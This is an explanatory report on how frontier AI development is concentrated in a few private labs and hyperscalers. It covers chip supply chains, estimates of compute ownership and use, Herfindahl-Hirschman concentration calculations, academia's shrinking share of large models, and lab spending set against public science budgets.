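# The concentration of frontier AI development in private companies, and what it means for public governance

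## What it takes to build a frontier model, and who supplies it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time that can do many kinds of work, such as writing prose and computer code, answering scientific questions or operating a computer for someone. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models using chips and data centres that are also almost all privately owned. Governments that want to regulate or use the models must therefore deal with systems they did not build and cannot easily inspect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the public and policymakers have only limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and test most of the advanced models.

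A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine its output for any input. During training, the model works through an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes errors. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training and inference both take compute, which can mean either the computing capacity that developers use or the number of calculations a task takes. A laboratory, or lab, is an organisation or a division of a larger company that develops frontier models. Labs design and train the models, but most do not own the chips they use, and they rely on other firms to manufacture those chips.

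### From a chip design to a working data centre

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a convenient example because outsiders have fairly good evidence about where OpenAI trained it and on what, though newer models have long since overtaken it.

The chip was the H100, designed by Nvidia, the Californian company that supplies more AI computing power than any other. AI chips are processors for the calculations of AI models, mainly the multiplication of large grids of numbers. Nvidia does not manufacture its own chips. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes the H100 using a process customised for Nvidia, which fits 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon (NVIDIA, 2022). SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States lead the separate industry that makes the fast memory beside the processor. Assembly companies such as ASE Group and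 Amkor then package and test finished chips. Google (whose chips are TPUs), Amazon (Trainium), AMD and, in China, Huawei design alternatives to Nvidia's chips. TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips working together. They constantly exchange intermediate results, so the data centre needs a very fast internal network as well as power and cooling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates, partly from satellite imagery, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, so 100,000 H100s would need a site of about 140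 megawatts.

Microsoft supplied the cluster and OpenAI paid to use it. Independent labs usually get computing capacity this way. They sign contracts with cloud companies, often for years ahead, to rent capacity that those companies own or have themselves rented. Microsoft is a hyperscaler, one of the largest owners of data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts five in the United States (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which together own most of the world's AI compute. All but Meta run large cloud businesses.

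Labs can also rent computing capacity from a "neocloud", a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The best known is CoreWeave, which supplies both OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers, so a lab's cloud provider may itself be renting the chips.

Lenders have recently become part of the supply chain too. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes the financing behind some of its chips. A company that exists only for this purpose borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip company Broadcom backs the debt.

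### Training and release

Much of the lab's own work starts before the machines are in place, with data. Developers and contract workers collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of what is harmful or useless. Next comes pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and picks up broad information about language and the world. This takes weeks or months, and it is the stage that needs the giant cluster.

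The result is a base model, which post-training then refines. In supervised fine-tuning, the lab trains the model further on a narrower set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. Post-training used to account for the smaller share of compute, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra compute during use, when a "reasoning" model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

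Published figures for a model's "training compute" normally cover only the final run and leave out earlier experiments and failed attempts, which can cost more. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the prospectus that the company spent at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and about two thirds or more on training, research and internal use.

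Before release, the lab builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. The lab then has to decide how much of the model to release. OpenAI kept GPT-4.5's weights private and sold access through ChatGPT and an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Cloud companies also act as distributors at this stage, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft all selling access to labs' models through their own services.

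The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This helps researchers and firms with little compute of their own, but the developer can't recall the model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Having the weights is also often not enough to reproduce the training. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the data that Stanford HAI uses, 45 were available through an API, and 80 were released without their training code.

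### Counting the calculations

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, where 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. A FLOP count measures the total computation a job takes, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse because chipmakers write the speed as "FLOPS".

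NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second for the 16-bit numbers common in training. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. Without it, the chip's peak speed is half that, or about 1,000 trillion operations (1e15 FLOP) a second. Chips in a real training run also spend time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume they achieve 40% of that speed.

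Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took around 2e25 FLOP.

- One H100 at 40% of 1e15 FLOP a second delivers 4e14 FLOP a second.
- 10,000 of them deliver 4e18 FLOP a second.
- 2e25 divided by 4e18 is 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

GPT-4's actual training run took longer, 90 to 100 days, probably on Nvidia's older and slower A100 chips. GPT-4 is now an old model and serves here only as a unit of measurement. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could have completed 23 such runs every month.

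The same calculation for GPT-4.5 gives about 1.2e26 FLOP with the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges for chips and days, and about 5.7e26 with the high ends. A separate Epoch AI list of models above 1e25 FLOP has GPT-4.5 at only 6.4e25, with the label "low-precision". The developers of several models on that list disclosed too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI inferred the compute from scores on standard tests. Where the true number is known, this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Any single training-compute figure for a closed model is probably accurate only to within a factor of a few, which matters for laws that attach duties to a compute threshold.

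Comparing fleets of chips also requires a common unit, because Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips differ in speed. A fleet's size in H100-equivalents is the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Owners* counts one million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses 8-bit speeds where a chip supports them, unlike the example above, which uses 16-bit speed. Because the conversion compares rated speeds, it can overstate the performance of a chip that runs slower in practice than its rating.

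### Why more compute has meant more capable models

More compute lets a developer train a model with more parameters, on more data, or both. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Researchers have found that performance improves fairly predictably as training compute increases, following curves known as scaling laws. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used data on 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 to separate the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to roughly 69%. At the frontier, they attributed 80–90% of performance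 to compute.

The link between compute and scores is much weaker away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores, and among the major developers the compute needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell 50-fold over the period. Followers can therefore match an old frontier model with much less compute, but a new frontier model still tends to need more than the last. One exception is GPT-5, which took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Epoch AI still thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total once experiments are counted, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The data from Mertens and colleagues end before GPT-5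 and rest mainly on one test, so they are strong evidence about the years when training runs kept growing but weaker evidence about what has happened since.

### The laboratories

The main labs differ in whether a larger company owns them and in how they get their chips.

| Lab | Corporate home | Where its compute comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Independent company | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
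| Anthropic | Independent company, on the stock market since November 2026 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google, also from Microsoft and SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Google (Alphabet) | Google's own fleet, largely TPUs |
| Meta's AI divisions | Inside Meta | Mostly Meta's own, with some rented from Google and CoreWeave |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Inside SpaceX | Mostly its own |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Inside large Chinese internet companies | No reliable public breakdown |
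| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax | Chinese AI companies | No reliable public breakdown |
| Mistral | Independent French company | Has rented from cloud companies |

A lab inside a hyperscaler shares the company's chips with other users. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its own products such as search and advertising, and outside cloud customers, including Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon also have internal labs, though Epoch AI judges them much less advanced than those at Google and Meta.

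Several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, publish the weights of leading models, so outsiders can study these models more closely than GPT or Claude. The labs' hardware is harder to assess. Epoch AI groups all chip buyers in mainland China together, and its totals exclude smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Mistral is Europe's main entrant. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 took about as much training compute as GPT-4.

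Some of these arrangements changed during 2026. SpaceX, which owns a competing lab, agreed to rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic. Anthropic is also trying to depend less on cloud companies that sell rival models. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) describes a plan in which outside partners will provide the sites, electricity and daily operation of data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity directly.

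## What is concentrated, and how to measure it

People who call frontier AI "concentrated" may mean that a few organisations produce the notable models, that a few companies own the chips, that a few labs use most of the compute, or that one lab is well ahead of the others. Each claim needs its own data, and the results differ a lot. OpenAI, for example, owns almost no chips but probably used more computing capacity than any other lab at the end of 2025. Google owned the most computing capacity, but its AI lab probably used less than half of it.

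### Who produces the models

Stanford HAI's AI Index is the usual source for measuring this concentration. Its chapter *Research and Development* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, to industry. Companies and universities built another five together, academia built one alone, and two came from other organisations. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, so these three companies account for about 44% of the list.

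Epoch AI compiles the list by hand. A model qualifies if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, was historically significant or is highly cited. The list is selective, and it gives a small model the same weight as a huge one. Anthropic has seven models on the list and Tsinghua University has four, but these counts are a poor guide to how the two compare in capability or budget. A developer with many variants will also score higher than one with a single strong release. The 91.6% figure is good evidence that universities now rarely produce a notable model on their own, but weaker evidence about who is at the frontier, since many of the 95 models were never near it.

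Two editions of the chapter give different national counts. The PDF lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, while Stanford HAI's web edition lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models. The editions may use different snapshots of Epoch AI's database, which keeps gaining old and new models, but this is a guess. A model counts toward every country where at least one of its authors is affiliated with an institution, so international projects can be counted more than once. The PDF's charts match its text, so 50 and 30 are the safer numbers. Both editions have about 1.7 American models for each Chinese one.

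### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also finds that Google owned the most, mainly because of its TPUs, with around a quarter of the world total, or roughly five million H100-equivalents.

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from sales. Nvidia discloses that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides this revenue among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's reported capital spending. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales for 2025 from 11% to about 13% because the lower figure implied that Nvidia's portion of Meta's spending had fallen during a building boom. It treats Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips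 as owned by the companies that designed them. The combined figure for the five companies is probably more reliable than any one company's share, because Nvidia's disclosures limit the error in the total but not in how it is divided among them.

These figures are based on sales, so they include chips not yet installed. They also depend on when the data were collected. Stanford HAI puts world capacity at the end of 2025 at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, while later work by Epoch AI puts it at about 20 million. Stanford HAI's series grows by 30–40% a quarter for most of 2025 but by only 3% in the last quarter, which suggests that the data for that quarter were incomplete.

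Smuggling is another gap in the data. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips entered mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Chinese customers have bought about 400,000 through official channels since 2022. Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from the hyperscalers' purchases, so smuggling mostly affects estimates for the other 29%.

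Governments own little of this hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) classes a machine as private if a company owns it, public if a government body or university owns it, and mixed if it has owners from both sectors or if a government paid for more than 25% of a private project. Companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The true private share may be higher, because companies publish less about their machines. But public bodies can rent private capacity, so they have access to more than the 15% they own.

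According to Epoch AI, "sovereign AI" projects are generally championed by national governments but still owned by corporations. Nvidia uses the term for data centres meant to make a country other than the United States more capable or independent in AI. These data centres brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates AI labs' chip use, regardless of who owns the chips. The estimates are for December 2025 and include research, training and inference.

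| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's fleet, times a rough share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's fleet, times a rough share |
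| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known data centres in Memphis |

The evidence is much better for some labs than for others. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides that power among generations of Nvidia chips, in proportion to what Nvidia was selling at the time, and converts each share into a number of chips. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, came to 1.64 million H100-equivalents. This is close to the first estimate, so the OpenAI figure is unlikely to be far off.

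OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even larger gap, although OpenAI might be expected to play down a rival. The two figures could both be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip.

The estimate for DeepMind depends on how Google divides its fleet. Google's finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Google Cloud sells access to Gemini, so Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use about 35% of the cloud half, along with 57% of the internal half. That gives DeepMind 46% of an operational fleet of about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, or just under 1.6 million. Neither the 35% nor the 57% is backed by much evidence, and Epoch AI calls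 the equivalent guess for Meta "vibe-sy". I wouldn't put much weight on OpenAI ranking above DeepMind, because their intervals overlap so much.

The table also counts cloud capacity inconsistently. Anthropic's total includes the capacity that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Claude for their own cloud customers, because Anthropic pays for it. OpenAI's total excludes the capacity that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its customers. Including it might raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%.

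The five medians sum to about 6.1 million. The labs' share of the world total depends on how many of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. The labs' share is then 38% or 51%. The second figure is somewhat too high, because slower installation would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI concluded that the five labs probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. That still looks likely, though their share could be close to half if installation is slow.

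Epoch AI doesn't fully break down how the remaining AI chips are used. Some probably go to smaller language-model developers and companies that run open-weight models, and others to the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements and to models for biology, robotics and images. So a few labs can dominate frontier development without using most of the world's AI chips.

### Who holds the capability lead

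The lead in AI capability changes hands often. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmark scores, for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has changed hands 17 times since then, according to a count that Epoch AI published in early July 2026 and The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI.

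The leading model changed much more often than the leading company. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, seven models in succession held the record between August 2025 and mid-June 2026. Six were OpenAI's, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. The other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, led for about three weeks from 18 November 2025.

The margins were small, however. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.0, with uncertainty intervals of roughly ten points each. Epoch AI also refits all the scores together when new results arrive, so a model can gain or lose a narrow lead without being retested. Developers can also tune models for the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a different composite index, ranked Anthropic first among the labs in early September 2026, OpenAI second and Meta third. Several labs were probably close together near the top,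 with OpenAI slightly ahead more often than any other lab on Epoch AI's measure. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

Rules that name a particular model will be out of date very quickly, as will an evaluation that takes six months, but the list of companies for a regulator to supervise changes far more slowly.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

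Competition authorities usually summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667. Because of the squaring, a firm with 40% adds 16 times as much to the index as a firm with 10%.

Under *Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is "highly concentrated" if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger would substantially lessen competition if it would raise the index by more than 100 points and either leave the market above 1,800 or give the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

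The table below uses Epoch AI's medians for compute use as an example. The middle columns are calculated as if the five labs were the whole market, and the last two measure the same labs against a world fleet of 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Lab | Share of the five labs' compute | Squared | Share of the world fleet | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
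| Anthropic | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| Sum | 100% | about 2,220 | 38% | about 325 |

The first result is well above the threshold for high concentration, and the second is far below it. The 325 counts only the five labs, and the other 62% of the fleet would add to it. But even if all the remaining users were as large as OpenAI, the total would be just under 1,000.

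Most of the 2,220 comes from treating these five labs as the whole market. The index is at least 2,000 for any five-firm market, so this choice alone puts it over 1,800, however many chips each lab has. The differences in size between the labs add only about 220 points. Most of the argument is therefore about which firms belong in the market, and that depends on what customers could switch to.

A company that needs a frontier model to write software gets nothing from a chip that ranks Instagram posts, so for that customer the world fleet is much too broad. If the same company would accept a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, the five-lab market is too narrow. And a lab that wants to rent chips faces a different market again, where the owners are the relevant firms. A rough index for chip ownership is possible with the shares above:

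- Google at about 25% adds 625, and Meta at about 10% adds 100.
- Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together have about 36%. That adds 432 if they are equal and up to about 750 if one of them is nearly as big as Google.
- The others add at most about 125, assuming that none is larger than CoreWeave, which has about 4%.

Ownership of compute therefore scores between 1,150 and 1,600, which is below the American threshold even though the five hyperscalers own 71% of it. The score counts every chip as available for rent, but Meta doesn't rent out its chips and Google keeps many of its own for itself, so the market for rented chips could be considerably more concentrated.

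An antitrust agency would not use these numbers, because it calculates market shares for a defined product, and much of the labs' compute goes to research that no customer buys. Still, a hypothetical merger shows how much the result depends on how the market is defined. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. If Meta's lab and SpaceXAI combined, the index would rise by about 326 points in the five-lab market, enough to trigger the presumption against the merger. Measured against the world fleet, it would rise by about 48 points, too few to trigger the presumption.

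The thresholds are also a policy choice. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the presumption at 2,500 points with an increase of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), so the five-lab market would not have met it. The 2023 version returned to the thresholds of 1,800 and 100 that the agencies first adopted in 1982. The Trump administration kept that version, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still cites it as current. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) judged it too early to tell how much the guidelines would change courts' analysis of mergers.

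### How quickly the shares could change

All the compute figures above are for the end of 2025, and the largest independent labs' compute has been growing faster than the world total. Epoch AI's median estimates put OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, about a 17-fold increase. Anthropic's rose from 209,000 to 1.19 million in 2025 alone, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled.

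Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year and doubles after ln 2 / ln(4/3) years, or about 2.4. They would have 40% by then, 60% after 3.8 years and 80% after 4.8. If the two labs were equal in size, a combined 60% would contribute 2 × 30², or 1,800, to the HHI. Even the broadest market, the whole world fleet, would therefore become highly concentrated within four years.

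Some evidence supports these growth rates in the short term. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure, and the hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing at about 70% a year. But the OpenAI trend rests on three year-end figures, and Anthropic started from a small base. Growth also can't continue at these rates indefinitely, because the two labs would need all the chips in the world after about five and a half years.

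Money will probably be the constraint before then. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. Once the leading labs use most of the available compute, they can grow only as fast as the total does. Epoch AI estimates that to keep quadrupling their compute, they would need the industry's spending to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Epoch AI expects the frontier labs to slow down, to dominate the industry, or both. If DeepMind and Meta grow just as fast, the spare capacity will run out sooner, but more labs will share it.

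Contracts can also shift shares much faster than this. Anthropic's 2026 rental from SpaceX covers the whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. With everything else at December 2025 levels, that transfer would raise the five-lab HHI by about 140 points. A merger that raised the HHI this much would exceed the guidelines' 100-point limit, but the two labs remain separate companies.

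## Why companies build the most capable models

Most explanations of why companies build the frontier models combine four claims: capability depends on compute, frontier compute costs more than research budgets allow, companies can raise the money because their models sell, and governments that could have paid for frontier models did not. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) gives a recent version of the commercial part. Access to compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. The article reviews existing work and has no new data. The companies' accounts for 2025 fit this cycle rather badly.

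### How compute came to matter

The claim about capability has the best support, since Mertens and colleagues attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. But compute didn't always separate one research group from another. According to *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), AI researchers before 2012 mostly used the same general-purpose processors and competed on their algorithms. That year, a University of Toronto team won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, with a neural network trained on two video-game graphics cards. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, soon became the main method in AI, and its results kept improving as researchers added chips.

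Training compute grew much faster than hardware improved. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that it doubled about every six months from the early 2010s, a rate that gives a million-fold increase over ten years. Moore's law, under which available computing power doubles about every two years, gives a 32-fold increase over the same period. Specialised AI chips made up part of the difference. Developers made up the rest by spending more money to run more chips for longer.

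Smaller models can still perform surprisingly well. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, came close to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its developers carefully selected and cleaned the training data. But similar scores on several benchmarks don't establish similar general capability, and other models had already overtaken Grok 4 by then. The result suggests that developers with modest budgets can follow behind the frontier, but it is weaker evidence that they can reach it.

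### What happened to universities

Ahmed and Wahed studied who gained when deep learning took off. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some on AI and others on subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. They treated the ImageNet result of 2012 as a natural experiment because hardly anyone had expected it. Using a statistical method called generalised synthetic control, they estimated from the non-AI conference data how many papers each group would have published at the AI conferences without deep learning. The difference between the actual number and that estimate is the estimated effect of deep learning.

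Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than estimated. Universities ranked in the world's top 50 gained almost as much, with 40 more papers, while those ranked 201–300 published 14 fewer than estimated and those ranked 301–500 published five fewer. The early divide was therefore mainly between rich institutions and poorer ones.

Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divide partly to compute, but their main method can't isolate its effect. Deep learning also raised the value of large datasets and of people who knew how to train neural networks, and an advantage in any of these could produce the same pattern. Their more specific evidence is the wording of the papers, which suggests that large technology firms published more in deep learning than either elite or lower-ranked universities.

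Universities did far worse at training large models than at publishing papers, which is much cheaper. Besiroglu and colleagues used a dataset of 650 notable machine-learning models and counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. University labs built around 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams built about 81% of them. Of the 23 models released that year with more than a billion parameters, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one. Even a university-led team with access to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's supercomputers used less than 1% of the compute used to train industry's largest model.

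Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found a similar shift in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (*Science*, 2023), which compiles indicators of industry's share of AI research over time but does not estimate a causal effect. By their count, industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. This probably differs from the 81% figure because the two studies define large models and treat joint projects differently.

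Most published research needed much less hardware. Among 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. But the two groups overlapped a lot, and only about 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team.

None of these studies covers the years after 2022, so their findings are dated. The AI Index's count for 2025 includes only one model built by universities alone, which is consistent with those findings but isn't directly comparable with the 81%. Academics have adapted by studying models that companies release. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT, a language model Google published in 2018, or related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Academics can now study open-weight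 models in the same way, but companies decide which models are available.

### Talent and data

Google hired all three members of the Toronto team within months of their ImageNet win. They were part of a larger movement of researchers from universities to companies. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms recruited from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020, according to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson.

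The latest figures for the United States and Canada show a shift toward academia. Stanford HAI counts 362 new AI PhDs who took jobs in academia, government or industry in 2022 and 442 in 2024, an increase of 22%. The number going to industry barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number going to academia rose from 79 to 145. By these counts, academia took 66 of the 80 additional graduates, and industry's share fell from 77% to 65%. In its summary, however, Stanford HAI attributes all of the growth to academia and describes industry's share as flat.

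This is good evidence that academia is no longer losing an ever larger share of new PhDs. But the 288 who joined companies in 2024 were the most in any year since 2010. The data don't show why the change happened. Universities may have become more attractive, or companies may have stopped increasing the number of people they hire straight from a PhD. The data also don't cover the experienced staff who know how to run a frontier training project.

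Chips aren't enough without those engineers. Besiroglu and colleagues explain that large clusters need specialists in distributed computing and people to deal with hardware failures during training. Most PhD research is done by one person or a small team, so a university that received 10,000 AI chips would still have to build an organisation to use them.

The role of data is harder to assess, and neither of the two compute-divide studies measures how much of the companies' lead comes from it. Ahmed and Wahed list companies' private datasets as one of their advantages, and these were probably important for products such as search and advertising. They matter less in the pre-training of language models, because universities can also collect text from the web. Companies have a clearer advantage in post-training, where they can learn from millions of users and pay experts to write examples. That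 advantage could grow if useful public text runs out, which one Epoch AI projection puts between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that AI-generated data can fully replace human data in pre-training.

### The cost of compute

OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave both figures in court during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, puts Anthropic's bill for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion.

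The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds American research and education across most of the sciences outside medicine. It received $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, according to Eos' *Science escapes largest cuts in latest budget bills*. Chemistry World's *Dramatic reductions proposed for US science agencies by Trump administration evaporate* reports that Congress rejected much deeper cuts proposed by the White House. The previous year's budgets for the NSF and two other large science funders come from a table in Physics Today.

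| Spending | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, computing | 2017 | about $30 million |
| OpenAI, computing | 2025 | about $16 billion |
| OpenAI, computing (planned) | 2026 | $50 billion |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure | 2025 | $7.33 billion |
| National Science Foundation | fiscal 2025 | $9.06 billion |
| National Science Foundation | fiscal 2026 | $8.75 billion |
| Department of Energy, Office of Science | fiscal 2025 | $8.24 billion |
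| National Institutes of Health | fiscal 2025 | $48.3 billion |

Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was about 80% of the NSF's budget, and OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is nearly six times the NSF's budget for that year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the companies' totals include the cost of serving customers and the US fiscal year starts in October. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 alone, which is more than any ordinary research grant could cover.

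The federal government as a whole could match OpenAI's planned spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) estimates total federal research and development funding at $192.2 billion in fiscal 2025. OpenAI's planned spending is about a quarter of that, and redirecting such an enormous sum would not be impossible.

Building the most capable models also cost much less when companies took the lead. OpenAI's computing bill for 2017 was a third of the $90 million annual budget that Ahmed and Wahed give for Carnegie Mellon University's robotics lab. They also cite an estimate of $35 million for training DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play the board game Go. Few universities could have spent that much on a single project, but a national research agency could have. High costs explain why universities can't catch up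 now, but they don't explain nearly as well why no public body was competing in 2017.

### Investors paid before customers did

In 2025, revenue covered less than 40% of costs at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Reuters. Its compute bill alone was about 1.6 times its revenue. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article by capefearadvisors, cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts for the same year, which show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion.

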